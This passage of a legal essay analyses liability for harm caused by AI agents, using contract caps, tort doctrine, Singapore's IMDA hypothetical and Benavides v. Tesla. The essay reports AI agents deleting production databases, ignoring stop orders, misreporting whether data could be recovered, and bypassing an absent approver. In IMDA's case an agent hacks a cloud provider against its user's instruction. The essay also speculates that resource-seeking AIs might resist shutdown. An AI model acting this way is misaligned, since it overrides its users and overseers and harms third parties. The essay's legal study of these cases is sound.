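Standard terms settle much of this in advance. Under Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, a customer who lets Cursor run code without review accepts all the risk, including data loss. If PocketOS had turned that feature on, it had accepted the risk before the agent started. Otherwise, somebody presumably approved the command, and Anysphere could blame that person. Schneider (2025) noted in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* that Anysphere had already added wording in June 2025 that put the risk of using Cursor's suggestions on users.

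The other suppliers use similar clauses. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* leave the customer to judge where an output needs human review. Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026) makes the customer responsible for backups. Replit's *Commercial Agreement* (2026) limits the company's liability to direct damages, and its separate guide to shared responsibility leaves the user to approve the agent's sensitive actions. But the guide also makes Replit responsible for backing up the databases it manages, which would help a customer in Lemkin's position.

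| Company | Role | Most it will pay a customer | Excluded losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anysphere | Agent maker | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Indirect losses, lost profits |
| Anthropic | Model maker | 12 months' fees | Indirect losses, including lost data and profits |
| Railway | Cloud host | 12 months' fees, but no cap for gross negligence | Lost data, the cost of recovering it, lost profits |
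| Replit | Agent maker and host | 12 months' fees | Indirect losses, lost profits, interruption of business |

Large customers can negotiate better terms. PocketOS may have been bound by Railway's standard *Terms of Service*, which also cap damages and send disputes to arbitration. Individuals get little more protection. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make users responsible for all actions Claude takes on their behalf and set the same cap on damages as Anysphere's terms.

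Some clauses also make customers cover third parties' claims. Replit's business customers must defend Replit and pay any judgment if their use of the platform harms a third party. Railway's enterprise customers must cover claims that arise from their own negligence, and Railway's liability cap does not limit what they owe. If a rental firm sued Railway and won, Railway could try to recover the money from PocketOS.

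### Why suing in tort seldom helps

A customer whose contract sets a low cap on liability might prefer to sue for negligence or a defective product, but the economic loss rule usually prevents this. Under the rule, a customer who loses only money because a product or service didn't work as expected must rely on the contract. The reasoning is that the buyer and seller could have bargained over the risk and set the price to match, and a tort suit would undo that bargain.

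Anysphere's current terms specify Texas law, and the Texas Supreme Court applied the rule in Southwestern Bell v. DeLanney (1991). A telephone company had left a businessman's advertisement out of the Yellow Pages, and he sued for negligence. The court held that he had lost only what the contract had promised him, so he could sue only for breach of contract. Anysphere could argue that the same is true of a customer whose project is spoiled by its coding agent. A customer who got around the rule would still face the cap, because Anysphere wrote it to cover tort claims too.

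Another version of the rule applies to people who have no contract with the defendant. In Southern California Gas Leak Cases (2019), a leak drove thousands of people from their homes near Los Angeles, and local businesses lost customers. The California Supreme Court refused to let those businesses recover lost income in negligence, because the leak had not injured anyone at the businesses or damaged their property. The court saw no clear way to limit the number of claims if every business that lost trade could sue. A rental firm suing Railway or Anthropic would face the same objection, though it could answer that its own booking records had disappeared. California also makes exceptions, and in J'Aire v. Gregory (1979) the same court let a restaurant sue its landlord's contractor for income it lost because the contractor worked slowly.

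Product liability covers damage to property other than the product itself, so if a deleted database counts as property, the rule would not block PocketOS's claim against Anthropic. American courts have not settled whether it does. In Ward General Insurance Services v. Employers Fire (2003), a California appeals court held that losing a database through an operator's error was not a "direct physical loss" under an insurance policy. New York's highest court held in Thyroff v. Nationwide (2007) that a person can sue over the wrongful taking of electronic records. Neither case involved a defective product. The European Union's new product liability rules count the loss of some data as a type of damage.

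### What a capped claim would have paid

Crane gives no dollar figure for PocketOS's loss, so this example uses invented sums. Suppose a similar company pays $200 a month for Cursor and $500 a month for Railway, and a deletion costs it $50,000 in emergency work, customer refunds and lost business. Anysphere's liability would be capped at $1,200 and Railway's at $6,000. Winning against both would bring in at most $7,200, about 14% of the loss, and a lawyer could easily charge more than that. The company would probably win less, because the contracts exclude lost business. Recovering the data would also shrink the claim, because the contracts exclude much of the remaining loss.

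In the formula for what a company expects to pay, a liability cap has the same effect as a shortage of assets. Anysphere may have plenty of money, but a customer paying $200 a month can recover at most $1,200. If the agent cost 100 such customers $50,000 each in a year, the harm would total $5 million, but Anysphere would owe at most $120,000, even if every customer sued and won. A safeguard that cost $200,000 a year and prevented most of that harm would be well worth having, but it would cost Anysphere more than the lawsuits could.

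Railway's exception for gross negligence, meaning an extreme lack of care, is the main gap in these defences. Gross negligence would have been hard to show in April 2026, when Railway could point to its dashboard safeguards and offsite backups. After a public warning, a second deletion of the same kind would be easier to call grossly negligent.

### What drove the fixes

Publicity explains why Replit's engineers worked through a weekend better than the sums at stake do. Lemkin had asked on X how anybody could use a tool in production if it "ignores all orders", as The Stack reports, and Masad answered him there. Crane urged Railway's customers to reconsider using the service and invited reporters to get in touch. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), a product announcement, attributes the new delay to an agent's deletion of a production database. Railway also had future sales to protect,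 because many of its users now arrive through an agent, according to Abdelwahab.

PocketOS bore the loss first, so it had reason to be careful even without the threat of a lawsuit. But that incentive works only if customers like PocketOS know the risk. Crane had bought a leading model, written safety rules and relied on guardrails that Cursor advertised, but he did not know what the token could do.

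The 48-hour delay already existed in Railway's dashboard, and engineers extended it to the API within about a week, which suggests that the repair was a small burden. Under the Hand test, weighing that burden against the loss of a customer's whole database makes a strong case for negligence. A claimant could also have cited the dashboard's delay as evidence, since it existed before the deletion and was not a later repair. Neither the threat of a lawsuit nor pressure from customers had led Railway to extend the delay to the API before the deletion.

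This is only moderate evidence that liability did not cause the fixes. A company would not announce that its lawyers had demanded a fix, and Railway's lawyers may have wanted one because of the risk of a gross negligence claim after a first incident. Still, the incidents show that suppliers can act quickly when they face almost no liability to the customer.

But publicity helps some victims more than others. Lemkin and Crane were founders who could get attention. Crane mentions another user who watched Cursor delete a dissertation after asking it to find duplicate articles, and a student is much less able to embarrass a supplier. Companies can also respond to legal risk by rewriting their contracts. In August 2026, Replit added mandatory arbitration and a ban on class actions to its consumer terms, with 30 days to opt out, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks such changes.

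Most of the fixes restricted what an agent could reach or made its actions reversible, and none depended on a better-trained model. Crane asked for such restrictions, including confirmations that an agent cannot complete on its own, because he regards written instructions to a model as advice it may not follow.

### When stopping causes the harm

Replit's agent broke a code freeze, which is a standing order to stop. Crane describes a clearer case of an agent ignoring an order to stop, from December 2025. A user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" to a Cursor agent, which acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team admitted to a critical bug in the mode that was supposed to restrain the agent.

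A court would probably regard that as a defect, since the product did not do what its maker intended. But stopping at once can also cause a loss. Suppose an agent is changing a traveller's flight, and the traveller presses stop after it has cancelled the old ticket but before it has bought the new one. The maker could face a complaint if the agent stops immediately and leaves the traveller without a seat, or if it buys the new ticket and so spends money after its user told it to stop.

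Who pays for the loss may depend on who ordered the halt. If the user did, the maker can argue that the user chose the consequences, though less convincingly if the agent gave no warning that the job was half done. If a supplier cut the agent off, the supplier's decision caused the loss. However, Railway's and Anthropic's business terms disclaim liability for lost data and other losses when they suspend a customer's access, for example over a security risk. Such clauses let a supplier shut off a dangerous agent without fearing a claim from its customer, but they also give the supplier less reason to avoid leaving work unfinished. Third parties have not agreed to these clauses, so a hotel or a buyer left with half a transaction could still sue in tort, subject to the economic loss rule.

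Better design can remove much of this dilemma. The stop control should work outside the model, by blocking the agent's commands or cancelling its credentials, so it works even if the model doesn't follow a typed instruction. It also has to stop any other programs or agents that the agent has started.

The task needs safe stopping points. Databases can group changes into transactions, which take effect completely or not at all, so an interruption leaves the data as it was. A task that runs across several companies' systems usually cannot be a single transaction. Its designer can instead put the steps in a safer order, such as reserving a new seat before cancelling the old one, or pair each step with an action that reverses it, such as a refund for a payment. An email cannot be unsent, so an agent should ask before sending an important one.

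After a stop, the agent should not improvise repairs. Abdelwahab observes that people who notice a mistake stop and ask for help, while agents tend to keep going and sometimes make things worse. Any rollback should follow a procedure people set in advance. The surrounding software, not the model, should record which steps the agent completed, because Lemkin's agent misinformed him about whether he could recover his data.

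The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone at PocketOS to stop it. Railway's new delay gives customers 48 hours to notice and reverse a deletion, which protects the data as long as someone is watching and the agent cannot shorten the delay.

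## Singapore's test question: an agent that departs from its instructions

PocketOS and Jason Lemkin each had a contract with a supplier, but a third party harmed by someone else's agent has no such contract and usually has to prove negligence. Solicitors Journal found no court case in 2026 that directly addressed the issue, but a group in Singapore has worked through a hypothetical case in detail. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, convened the group of more than 20 members of the country's legal community between March and May 2026. They included employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta, who did not speak for their employers.

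In IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a user called Alice has a personal assistant agent that operates a web browser for her. Company Y sells the agent and built it on another company's model. Alice keeps her name, phone number and card details in a document stored with a cloud provider, Z, and has given the agent a link to the document. With every new task, she tells the agent to ask her before any sensitive or high-impact step, such as a purchase.

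Alice asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent cannot open the document. It hacks into Z's servers, despite their industry-standard security. The hack prolongs Z's outage and exposes documents belonging to other people, some of whom lose money to identity thieves. The agent's written reasoning shows that it considered the hack a high-impact step and would have consulted Alice, but she was asleep and the class might fill up. The story resembles the Australian fitness-class booking, but here Alice had told the agent to ask first.

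### Duty, breach and causation

To win a negligence claim, Z and the people whose data leaked must show that a defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it, and so caused a loss of a foreseeable kind. The group generally agreed that anyone in the chain could foresee that carelessness might hurt people like them. Singapore's courts also require proximity, meaning a sufficiently close and direct relationship between the two sides. They apply the same test to pure economic loss, which American courts often exclude under a separate rule.

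Proximity is an obstacle here because Company Y has never dealt with the people whose documents leaked, and a duty to protect them might become a duty to protect everyone. But companies intend these agents for large-scale use and customers expect them to patch security holes, so a company can't easily claim that it never had outsiders in mind. Some members added that the more control a company has over an agent's design and use, the stronger the case for a duty.

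Breach depends on what each party could have done. The group listed what each one controlled and what care might have required.

| Party | What it controls | What care might have required | Its best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Training and safety tests | Train the model to follow instructions and avoid illegal acts; disclose how reliably it asks for confirmation | It could not know how others would use the model |
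| Maker of the browser tool | The software that carries out the model's clicks | Perhaps block known harmful sites | The tool worked correctly |
| Company Y | The agent's design, permissions and approval features | Test whether the agent obeys users; build in human approval; disclose remaining risks | It warned that the agent might act unexpectedly |
| Alice | Her instructions and supervision | Tell the agent to ask first; perhaps monitor it | She did tell it |
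| Z | Its own security | Industry-standard protection | It had that protection |

Alice did most of what the group would expect from a "reasonable non-technical user". She could also have watched the agent, but an assistant is much less useful if she has to watch it at midnight. The companies' position is less clear, because nobody has settled how many safeguards are enough. According to an essay in Noema, American law holds AI developers liable only if they omit well-established precautions that the victim can prove would have prevented the injury.

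The group accepted that the hack in Alice's case might have happened even though everyone took reasonable care. The victims would then bear their own losses, and negligence law would give the companies no reason to do more. The American lawyer Donald Hawthorne raises the same problem in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questioning whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to outsiders.

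Causation is no easier to prove. The agent's reasoning suggests that it knew Alice's rule and set it aside, so a stricter prompt would probably have made no difference. That helps Alice, but such reasoning may not be accurate, and the same is true of the PocketOS agent's list of the rules it broke. To hold the model maker liable, Z would have to show that better training would have prevented the hack. Some members thought this nearly impossible, because nobody can say how much training data is enough and the developer may keep its code secret. Others replied that courts have handled difficult evidence before and could adapt.

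### Whether anyone could have expected it

Harm can count as foreseeable even if nobody could have predicted exactly how it would happen, as long as that type of harm could be expected. In Hughes v Lord Advocate (1963), workmen left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps, and a boy knocked a lamp into it. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion that followed, but burns were foreseeable, so the boy won. IMDA's group discussed a trading agent that steals from other users' accounts. Its deployer might never have imagined the theft, but could certainly have foreseen a trading agent losing people money.

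The result depends on how broadly a court describes the type of harm. If the type is "financial loss", Company Y should have foreseen it. If it is "loss from a break-in at a cloud provider", Y can argue that hacking goes far beyond what anyone would expect of an assistant that books restaurants. Some members answered that everyone now knows agents behave unpredictably, so whoever builds or uses one accepts that risk. But a person can expect unpredictable behavior without foreseeing any particular type of harm.

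English lawyers took a firmer position in July 2026. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* is a non-binding legal statement on unintended harm. In its main passage on autonomy, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce thought it highly likely that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Much would depend on the AI's capabilities, how much autonomy it had, and how closely people supervised it or should have.

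The taskforce was far more lenient about misuse by criminals. A developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable for it unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the company could have prevented the misuse but didn't. So a company has a better defence if a thief directs the agent to hack Z than if the agent hacks Z on its own.

The taskforce applied foreseeability to the kind of act, while IMDA's group mostly applied it to the type of harm. Slaughter and May place the foreseeability of the act under causation, where an unexpected act can break the link between a defendant's carelessness and the loss. The taskforce's version gives Company Y more room to argue, because the company could more easily call a hack unforeseeable than a financial loss.

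Published incidents are shrinking that room. The press widely covered the database deletions at Replit and PocketOS, and *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) collects other examples. In March 2026 the New York Times reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000), and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. A month earlier, a software maintainer reported that an agent had published a personal attack after its code was rejected.

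The incident closest to Alice's case came from IMDA's own discussions. An agent had fixed a bug and needed approval from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. It found a way around the approval and released the fix. A developer that knows of such incidents would struggle to argue that nobody could expect an agent to bypass an absent approver. The argument that developers should also expect hacking is weaker because it rests on fewer and less certain reports, but the Australian allegation strengthens it.

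Courts judge foreseeability as of the time of the careless conduct, so reports from 2026 do little to help someone an agent harmed in 2024. The reports also count more against a developer than against a consumer like Alice, who can't be expected to follow news about coding tools. Foreseeability alone does not prove carelessness. Under the Hand test, it raises the probability of an accident that a company should have considered, which makes more precautions worth their cost.

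### The case for strict liability

Most of the group thought that existing law, with some adaptation, could deal with many cases involving agents. They also expected claimants, especially consumers, to have serious trouble proving fault. The group disagreed about strict liability and recommended no particular law.

Supporters argued that victims would no longer have to trace the fault through training, design and use, and that companies would give their agents narrower tasks and better safeguards. Some drew an analogy with Rylands v Fletcher (1868), in which water from a landowner's reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The English rule from that case makes a landowner pay, even without negligence, when something dangerous escapes from an unusual use of the land. Other members were reluctant to class AI agents as dangerous things.

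Opponents worried that liability would be open-ended, since harm from an agent can spread much further than harm from a defective appliance. They also argued that strict liability would discourage care by treating careful and careless companies the same. That objection is weak because a careful company's agents cause fewer accidents, so it pays less, as the deployer in the booking example did when it added a confirmation step. The risk that users would become careless is more serious if the law never makes them bear any of the loss.

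The group considered compromises, including strict liability only for high-risk uses, a cap on damages, and a limit based on how far removed the victim is from the agent. Under the last, a company might have to compensate Z, whose servers the agent entered, but not the people whose documents leaked. Another option was to keep negligence but presume fault unless the company disproves it, which would put the burden of proof on the party that has the records.

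### The problem with treating an agent as an employee

Courts could plausibly extend employers' vicarious liability to AI agents, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025). But that liability covers only acts within the scope of employment. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, an employee acts outside that scope when pursuing an independent course of conduct not meant to serve any purpose of the employer. In Lisa M. v. Henry Mayo Newhall Memorial Hospital (1995), for instance, the California Supreme Court held that a hospital was not vicariously liable for an employee's sexual assault.

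If courts applied the same rule to AI, a deployer would be liable when its agent did the assigned job badly, but might escape liability when the agent abandoned the job. The deployer would then have a reason to argue in court that its agent had strayed as far as possible from the job.

This would not excuse every departure, because the scope of employment is wider than the employer's instructions. In Limpus v London General Omnibus (1862), a bus driver obstructed a rival's bus although his employer had forbidden it. The company still had to pay because he had been trying to advance its business. Alice's agent hacked Z to finish the task she had given it, so a court might find that it was still doing its job. An agent that diverts its operator's computing power to mining cryptocurrency, as one reportedly did, would be much harder to connect to any assignment. Courts would also have to use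 a test that judges developed for people to decide what purpose the software had.

Yao makes a similar distinction using the agent's log. If the log connects the harmful step to the user's goal, the agent chose an unauthorised means. Yao compares the user to someone who hires an independent contractor and is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. If there is no connection, the agent was on what lawyers call a frolic, and the user's vicarious liability ends. Alice is not automatically liable under either analogy. Yao would instead look to the companies that gave the agent its powers and failed to restrict them, and would hold the developer strictly liable for a design defect if the agent was on a frolic. That closes the liability gap only where courts accept that an agent is a product and apply truly strict liability to its design.

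A simpler solution is to judge the deployer's own conduct. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that American employers are directly liable for negligence in selecting, supervising or controlling the people who act for them, even when vicarious liability does not apply. In Ponticas v. K.M.S. Investments (1983), a Minnesota landlord hired an apartment manager without properly checking his criminal record, and the manager used a passkey to enter a tenant's home and attack her. The landlord was liable for giving him the key, even though no employer would want its manager to do that.

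For an AI agent, the equivalent of the passkey is a password or token. When an agent departs from its task, a court can ask why the deployer gave it access it did not need, whether the deployer required confirmation for risky steps, and how the deployer responded to earlier warnings. The departure gives the court a reason to examine these choices and does not excuse them. California's bar on blaming the AI has a similar effect.

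English law does not use the employment analogy. The taskforce concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI tool, because it is not a person, although an employer can be liable for an employee who uses one carelessly. An organisation also keeps some duties even when someone else does the work. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) explains that an NHS trust can remain liable to patients for harm from a supplier's AI tool and then seek a contribution from the supplier.

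Contract law can create a similar gap when courts look for a human intention behind the software. In Quoine v B2C2 (2020), a fault at Quoine's Singapore cryptocurrency exchange led trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine argued that B2C2, the trader on the other side, must have known this was a mistake. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when writing the program, found no such knowledge, and upheld the trades. This test works for software that follows fixed rules, but an AI agent can make a choice that no programmer or user considered, and a company might then use its own ignorance as a defence.

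### Mobley v. Workday

In one American case, agency law has helped a plaintiff sue an AI supplier. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging that its AI discriminated against applicants by race, age and disability. Workday was not the employer that had turned him down, so Mobley needed a legal basis for holding it liable.

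In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing supported the claim that it recruited candidates. But she let the argument that Workday was its customers' agent go forward. She found it plausible that the customers had delegated to Workday their traditional function of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). "Agent" here means a company that acts for another, not an AI agent, and federal discrimination law covers employers' agents directly. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces that law, supported the argument that Workday was an agent. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) attributes the decision partly to the court's wish to avoid loopholes in liability.

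In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to go ahead as a collective action, which other applicants could choose to join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that she thought common evidence could answer the main question, which was whether Workday's system disadvantaged applicants over 40. Workday objected that the group might number hundreds of millions. Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice", as quoted in JCA's *Hiring Discrimination Lawsuit Claiming Ageism*. People who were 40 or older when they applied through Workday, at any time since September 2020, had until March 7, 2026 to join.

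Lin has since held that job applicants can bring age claims based on a system's discriminatory effect, without proving intent, according to HR Dive. She dismissed some other claims in the same ruling. In June 2026 she let claims under California's employment discrimination law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from California, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. By then, more than three years after Mobley sued, no court had decided whether the software discriminates.

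The collective action matters as much as the agency theory. Rejected applicants seldom know why an employer said no, and damages for one lost chance of an interview would rarely cover a lawyer's fees. Combining thousands of such claims makes enforcement more likely and gives a vendor a reason to test its software before anyone sues. But the agency theory depends on discrimination statutes, and the people whose documents leaked from Z have no similar law to rely on. Workday's software also allegedly did what employers had delegated to it. If an AI agent did something its customers had never delegated, the vendor could argue that it was not acting for them at all, which would raise the scope problem again.

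### When several parties are at fault

Responsibility for an agent is usually split among the parties in its supply chain, because each controls something different. IMDA's group expected model makers to guard against general risks and parties closer to the task to guard against specific ones. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports that the English taskforce similarly thought makers of general-purpose models would not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms further down the chain. IMDA notes that control over the most advanced agents may shift back toward model makers.

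A court that finds more than one defendant at fault has to decide what each owes the victim. Under several liability, each pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole sum from any of them, and whoever pays can then claim a contribution from the others. Many American states have restricted joint and several liability.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a start-up's agent causes $100,000 of harm a year, and a court finds the start-up 70% at fault and the model maker 30%. The start-up has only $10,000. Under several liability, each company owes only its own share, so the victims get $30,000 from the model maker and $10,000 from the start-up, and lose the other $60,000. Under joint liability, the model maker must also cover what the start-up can't pay, so it pays $90,000 and the victims recover everything. If better training would cost the model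 maker $50,000 a year and prevent all the harm, the training would save it money under joint liability but not under several liability. This assumes that every victim sues and wins.

Joint liability therefore helps when the company nearest the victim is judgment-proof. It doesn't make the start-up more careful, since the start-up loses its $10,000 either way. The model maker might respond by refusing to supply small companies or requiring them to buy insurance. Contracts between the companies, including the liability caps described earlier, can determine who ultimately bears the cost.

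Joint liability under negligence still requires proof that somebody was at fault. IMDA's group discussed a strict version in which the law would name a set of companies and let victims claim from any of them. One company could pay first and then recover from the rest, so that victims would not have to wait through years of argument over technical evidence and each company's share, though it would be difficult to choose which company pays first.

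### Building confirmation into the agent

Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for deciding whether a developer has taken enough care. The developer would have to make the agent ask for confirmation before any action that is irreversible, financially significant, legally important or likely to affect outsiders. The agent would also have to show its sources and how certain it is, check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep a tamper-evident log. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex already ask for approval before some technical operations. Yao wants similar checks before an agent commits someone to a payment or publishes a claim about a stranger.

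The standard would have dealt with the Davos sponsorship easily, because a spending limit or an approval screen would have stopped the agent before it promised $31,000. Alice's case is harder, because she had already asked for confirmation and the model's reasoning led it to act without it. Company Y would have needed separate software to hold the action until she approved it. Such software can recognise a payment page but might miss a hack, which can look like ordinary clicks and keystrokes. Limiting the agent to the booking site and Alice's own document would probably have protected Z better than asking Alice to approve each step.

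An agent that met the standard would also have waited for Alice to wake up, and she might have missed the class. A rival's agent that didn't wait might have got her a place, so customers may prefer the less careful product until somebody has to pay for the harm. Users can also turn confirmations off. Yao would count that choice against the user if it was informed, but would not let it excuse a developer that allowed unlimited autonomy for legally significant acts. Yao concedes that people may come to click "approve" out of habit, and that nobody has yet tested the standard's effect.

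The standard's main advantage is that a court can check whether a developer met it. Yao would also let courts draw conclusions against a company that kept poor logs, which would help claimants who cannot otherwise prove what happened. But the standard would also strengthen the preference for visible precautions that Shavell identified. A developer could add all the required screens and leave the model just as inclined to get around them. The standard is also less specific about interruptibility. Yao mentions thresholds for interrupting an agent in sensitive areas, but does not list a working stop control among the main requirements.

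### Finding out which AI acted

Nobody can sue until they know whose agent caused the harm. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household that asks an AI to speed up its internet connection. The AI makes 17 copies of itself and consults several other companies' models, and one of these AIs connects the house to a defense contractor's network. When the FBI arrives, some of the AIs no longer exist and nobody claims the one that authorised the connection.

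Arbel and colleagues propose that the law create "algorithmic corporations", run by AIs and owned by identifiable people. Each corporation could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An AI would need the corporation's digital certificate to act on its behalf, so anyone dealing with the AI could trace the owner. Owners might be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented, and the corporation could lose its own assets.

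The certificate would work well for purchases and contracts, because a seller can refuse to deal with an AI that doesn't have one. But Alice's agent would not have needed a certificate to break into Z. The scheme could still help if the law required certificates for access to computing power, since investigators could then trace an intrusion to the account that ran the agent. That would make enforcement more likely, but an owner who put little money into the corporation could leave it unable to pay damages.

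Arbel and colleagues also want to deter the AIs themselves. They argue that an AI with long-term goals needs money and computing power, so it would avoid harmful acts that might cause its corporation to lose either. This depends on AIs having stable goals and responding to incentives much as people do. Deterring AIs this way could also make them harder to stop, because an AI that protects its resources to pursue its goals may have the same reason to avoid being switched off.

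## Benavides v. Tesla: a system used outside its designed conditions

Benavides v. Tesla is the closest a jury has come to deciding whether a maker must confine an automated system to the conditions it was designed for. Tesla told drivers to use part of Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, only on highways, but did not stop them from switching it on elsewhere. In 2019 a driver using it on a rural Florida road hit a parked vehicle, killing one person and badly injuring another. In August 2025 the jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million. Tesla's main defence was that the driver, who was supposed to be supervising, was to blame. A company whose AI agent causes harm while a user is meant to be watching could make the same argument.

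Most of the facts below come from Judge Beth Bloom's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), in which she decided which claims could go to trial.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

George McGee bought a Tesla Model S in early 2019, partly to help with a 100-mile drive from Boca Raton to Key Largo. Autopilot combined cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead with steering that keeps the car in its lane. Engineers class this as a Level 2 system, which means the driver must watch the road and stay ready to take over.

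On April 25, 2019, McGee was a few miles from home on Card Sound Road, a two-lane road with little lighting where people often walk or stop their cars. Off the highway, Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph, which overrode the limit but left the automatic steering on. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did not brake or sound an alert. It ran the stop sign and hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides died, and Angulo was severely injured.

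McGee told the emergency operator that he had been looking down. He later accepted that watching the road was his job. But he also testified that he had thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and expected it to stop for a parked car.

### Roads, attention and warnings

Bloom dismissed two of the four claims that Benavides's family and Angulo made. In their manufacturing defect claim, they suggested that mistakes in AI software might count as manufacturing defects, which is close to Herbosch's proposal for inadequate training data. Bloom rejected this claim because there was no evidence that McGee's car departed from Tesla's design. Bloom also dismissed their claim of negligent misrepresentation, the kind of claim that Moffatt won against Air Canada, because neither victim had relied on anything Tesla said. The other two claims, design defect and failure to warn, remained, and bystanders can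 bring both in Florida.

Under Florida law, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The plaintiffs' first alternative was to restrict Autopilot by type of road, a measure often called geofencing. Engineers call the conditions a system is designed to handle its operational design domain, which is a car's closest equivalent to an agent's scope. Tesla wrote in the owner's manual that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet drivers could switch it on along Card Sound Road. Alan Moore, an expert for the plaintiffs, said Tesla had the technology to prevent this. The 45 mph limit supports his claim, since the car was already treating the road differently from a highway.

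The second alternative was better driver monitoring. The car checked for hands on the wheel and, after repeated warnings, locked an inattentive driver out of Autopilot. This lockout, called a "strikeout", was a weak stop control because a driver could clear it by shifting into park and back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, and he often pulled over, cleared the lockout this way, and continued with Autopilot on. On the trip that ended in the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning chime away from another. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access.

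The plaintiffs also argued that the car should have braked for the Tahoe, which would have required it to overrule a driver who was pressing the accelerator. The first two alternatives would have limited only the automation and left the driver in charge.

On failure to warn, Bloom found that the messages on the car's screen were more like instructions than warnings, because they told drivers to pay attention without saying what could happen if they didn't. The warnings in the manual appeared clear, but McGee had never read it. In Florida, not reading a warning usually defeats a failure-to-warn claim, but Bloom let this one go to trial because another expert, Mary Cummings, testified that the manual was hard to reach through the touchscreen. Bloom also thought a jury might doubt that the danger of relying on Autopilot was obvious, given Tesla's public claims, such as a commercial stating that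 the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". A developer that advertises an agent as able to work alone could weaken its own warnings in the same way.

### Tesla's defence

After the verdict, Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn it or order a new trial. Tesla argued that more than 70 models had driver-assistance systems in 2019, but only the Cadillac CT6 limited its system to certain roads. That system was hands-free, which Tesla called a different kind of product. Tesla also said that only four models used a camera to watch the driver and that industry guidance left drivers to decide where to use Level 2 systems. Florida law, it argued, requires juries to judge a design by the state of the art when the product was made.

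Evidence that it led the industry had helped OpenAI defeat Walters's claim, but similar evidence was not enough for Tesla. American courts have long accepted that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios, which would have warned them of a storm, even though most tugs did not carry them. The Cadillac is good evidence of what was feasible in 2019, though not of what was customary.

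Tesla's argument about causation was stronger. McGee drove the road every week and knew the stop sign was there. His hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds, and other drivers have run that stop sign without Autopilot. Cummings conceded that she could not know whether McGee would have ignored his phone if he had been driving without Autopilot. Bloom answered that an injury can have more than one cause, and that McGee would probably have paid more attention if Tesla had reduced the temptation to rely on the system. This is plausible, but nobody can prove it for a single crash.

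Tesla also argued that restricting Autopilot to certain roads would have made it less useful and slowed its improvement, because it would have gathered data on fewer roads. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla left Autopilot unrestricted in order to collect that data. Under the Hand test, much of the burden of the precaution was therefore the loss of usefulness and data. A developer that narrows what its agent can do gives up much the same things.

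### What the jury awarded

The verdict came on August 1, 2025. The figures below come from a Reuters report in the Deccan Herald and from Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

| Part of the award | Amount |
|---|---|
| All compensatory damages | $129 million |
| McGee's 67% share, which Tesla does not pay | About $86 million |
| Tesla's 33% share | $42.6 million |
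| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
| Tesla's total | About $243 million |

McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately. Florida generally makes each party pay only for its own share of the fault, so the plaintiffs could not collect McGee's share of the damages from Tesla. They had offered to settle with Tesla for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025), but the company refused. It presumably expected to do better at trial or wanted to avoid encouraging other claims.

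Florida allows punitive damages against a carmaker only for a reckless disregard for human life "equivalent to manslaughter". Months before the trial, in Tesla v. Banner (2025), a state appeals court had refused to allow them in a case over another Autopilot crash because it considered the system state of the art. Judge Bloom found Benavides different because there was evidence that federal investigators had recommended restricting such systems, that other manufacturers had avoided the danger, and that Tesla could have done so too. Tesla says the investigators' report "crumbled away" as evidence at trial, so it may not have influenced the jury.

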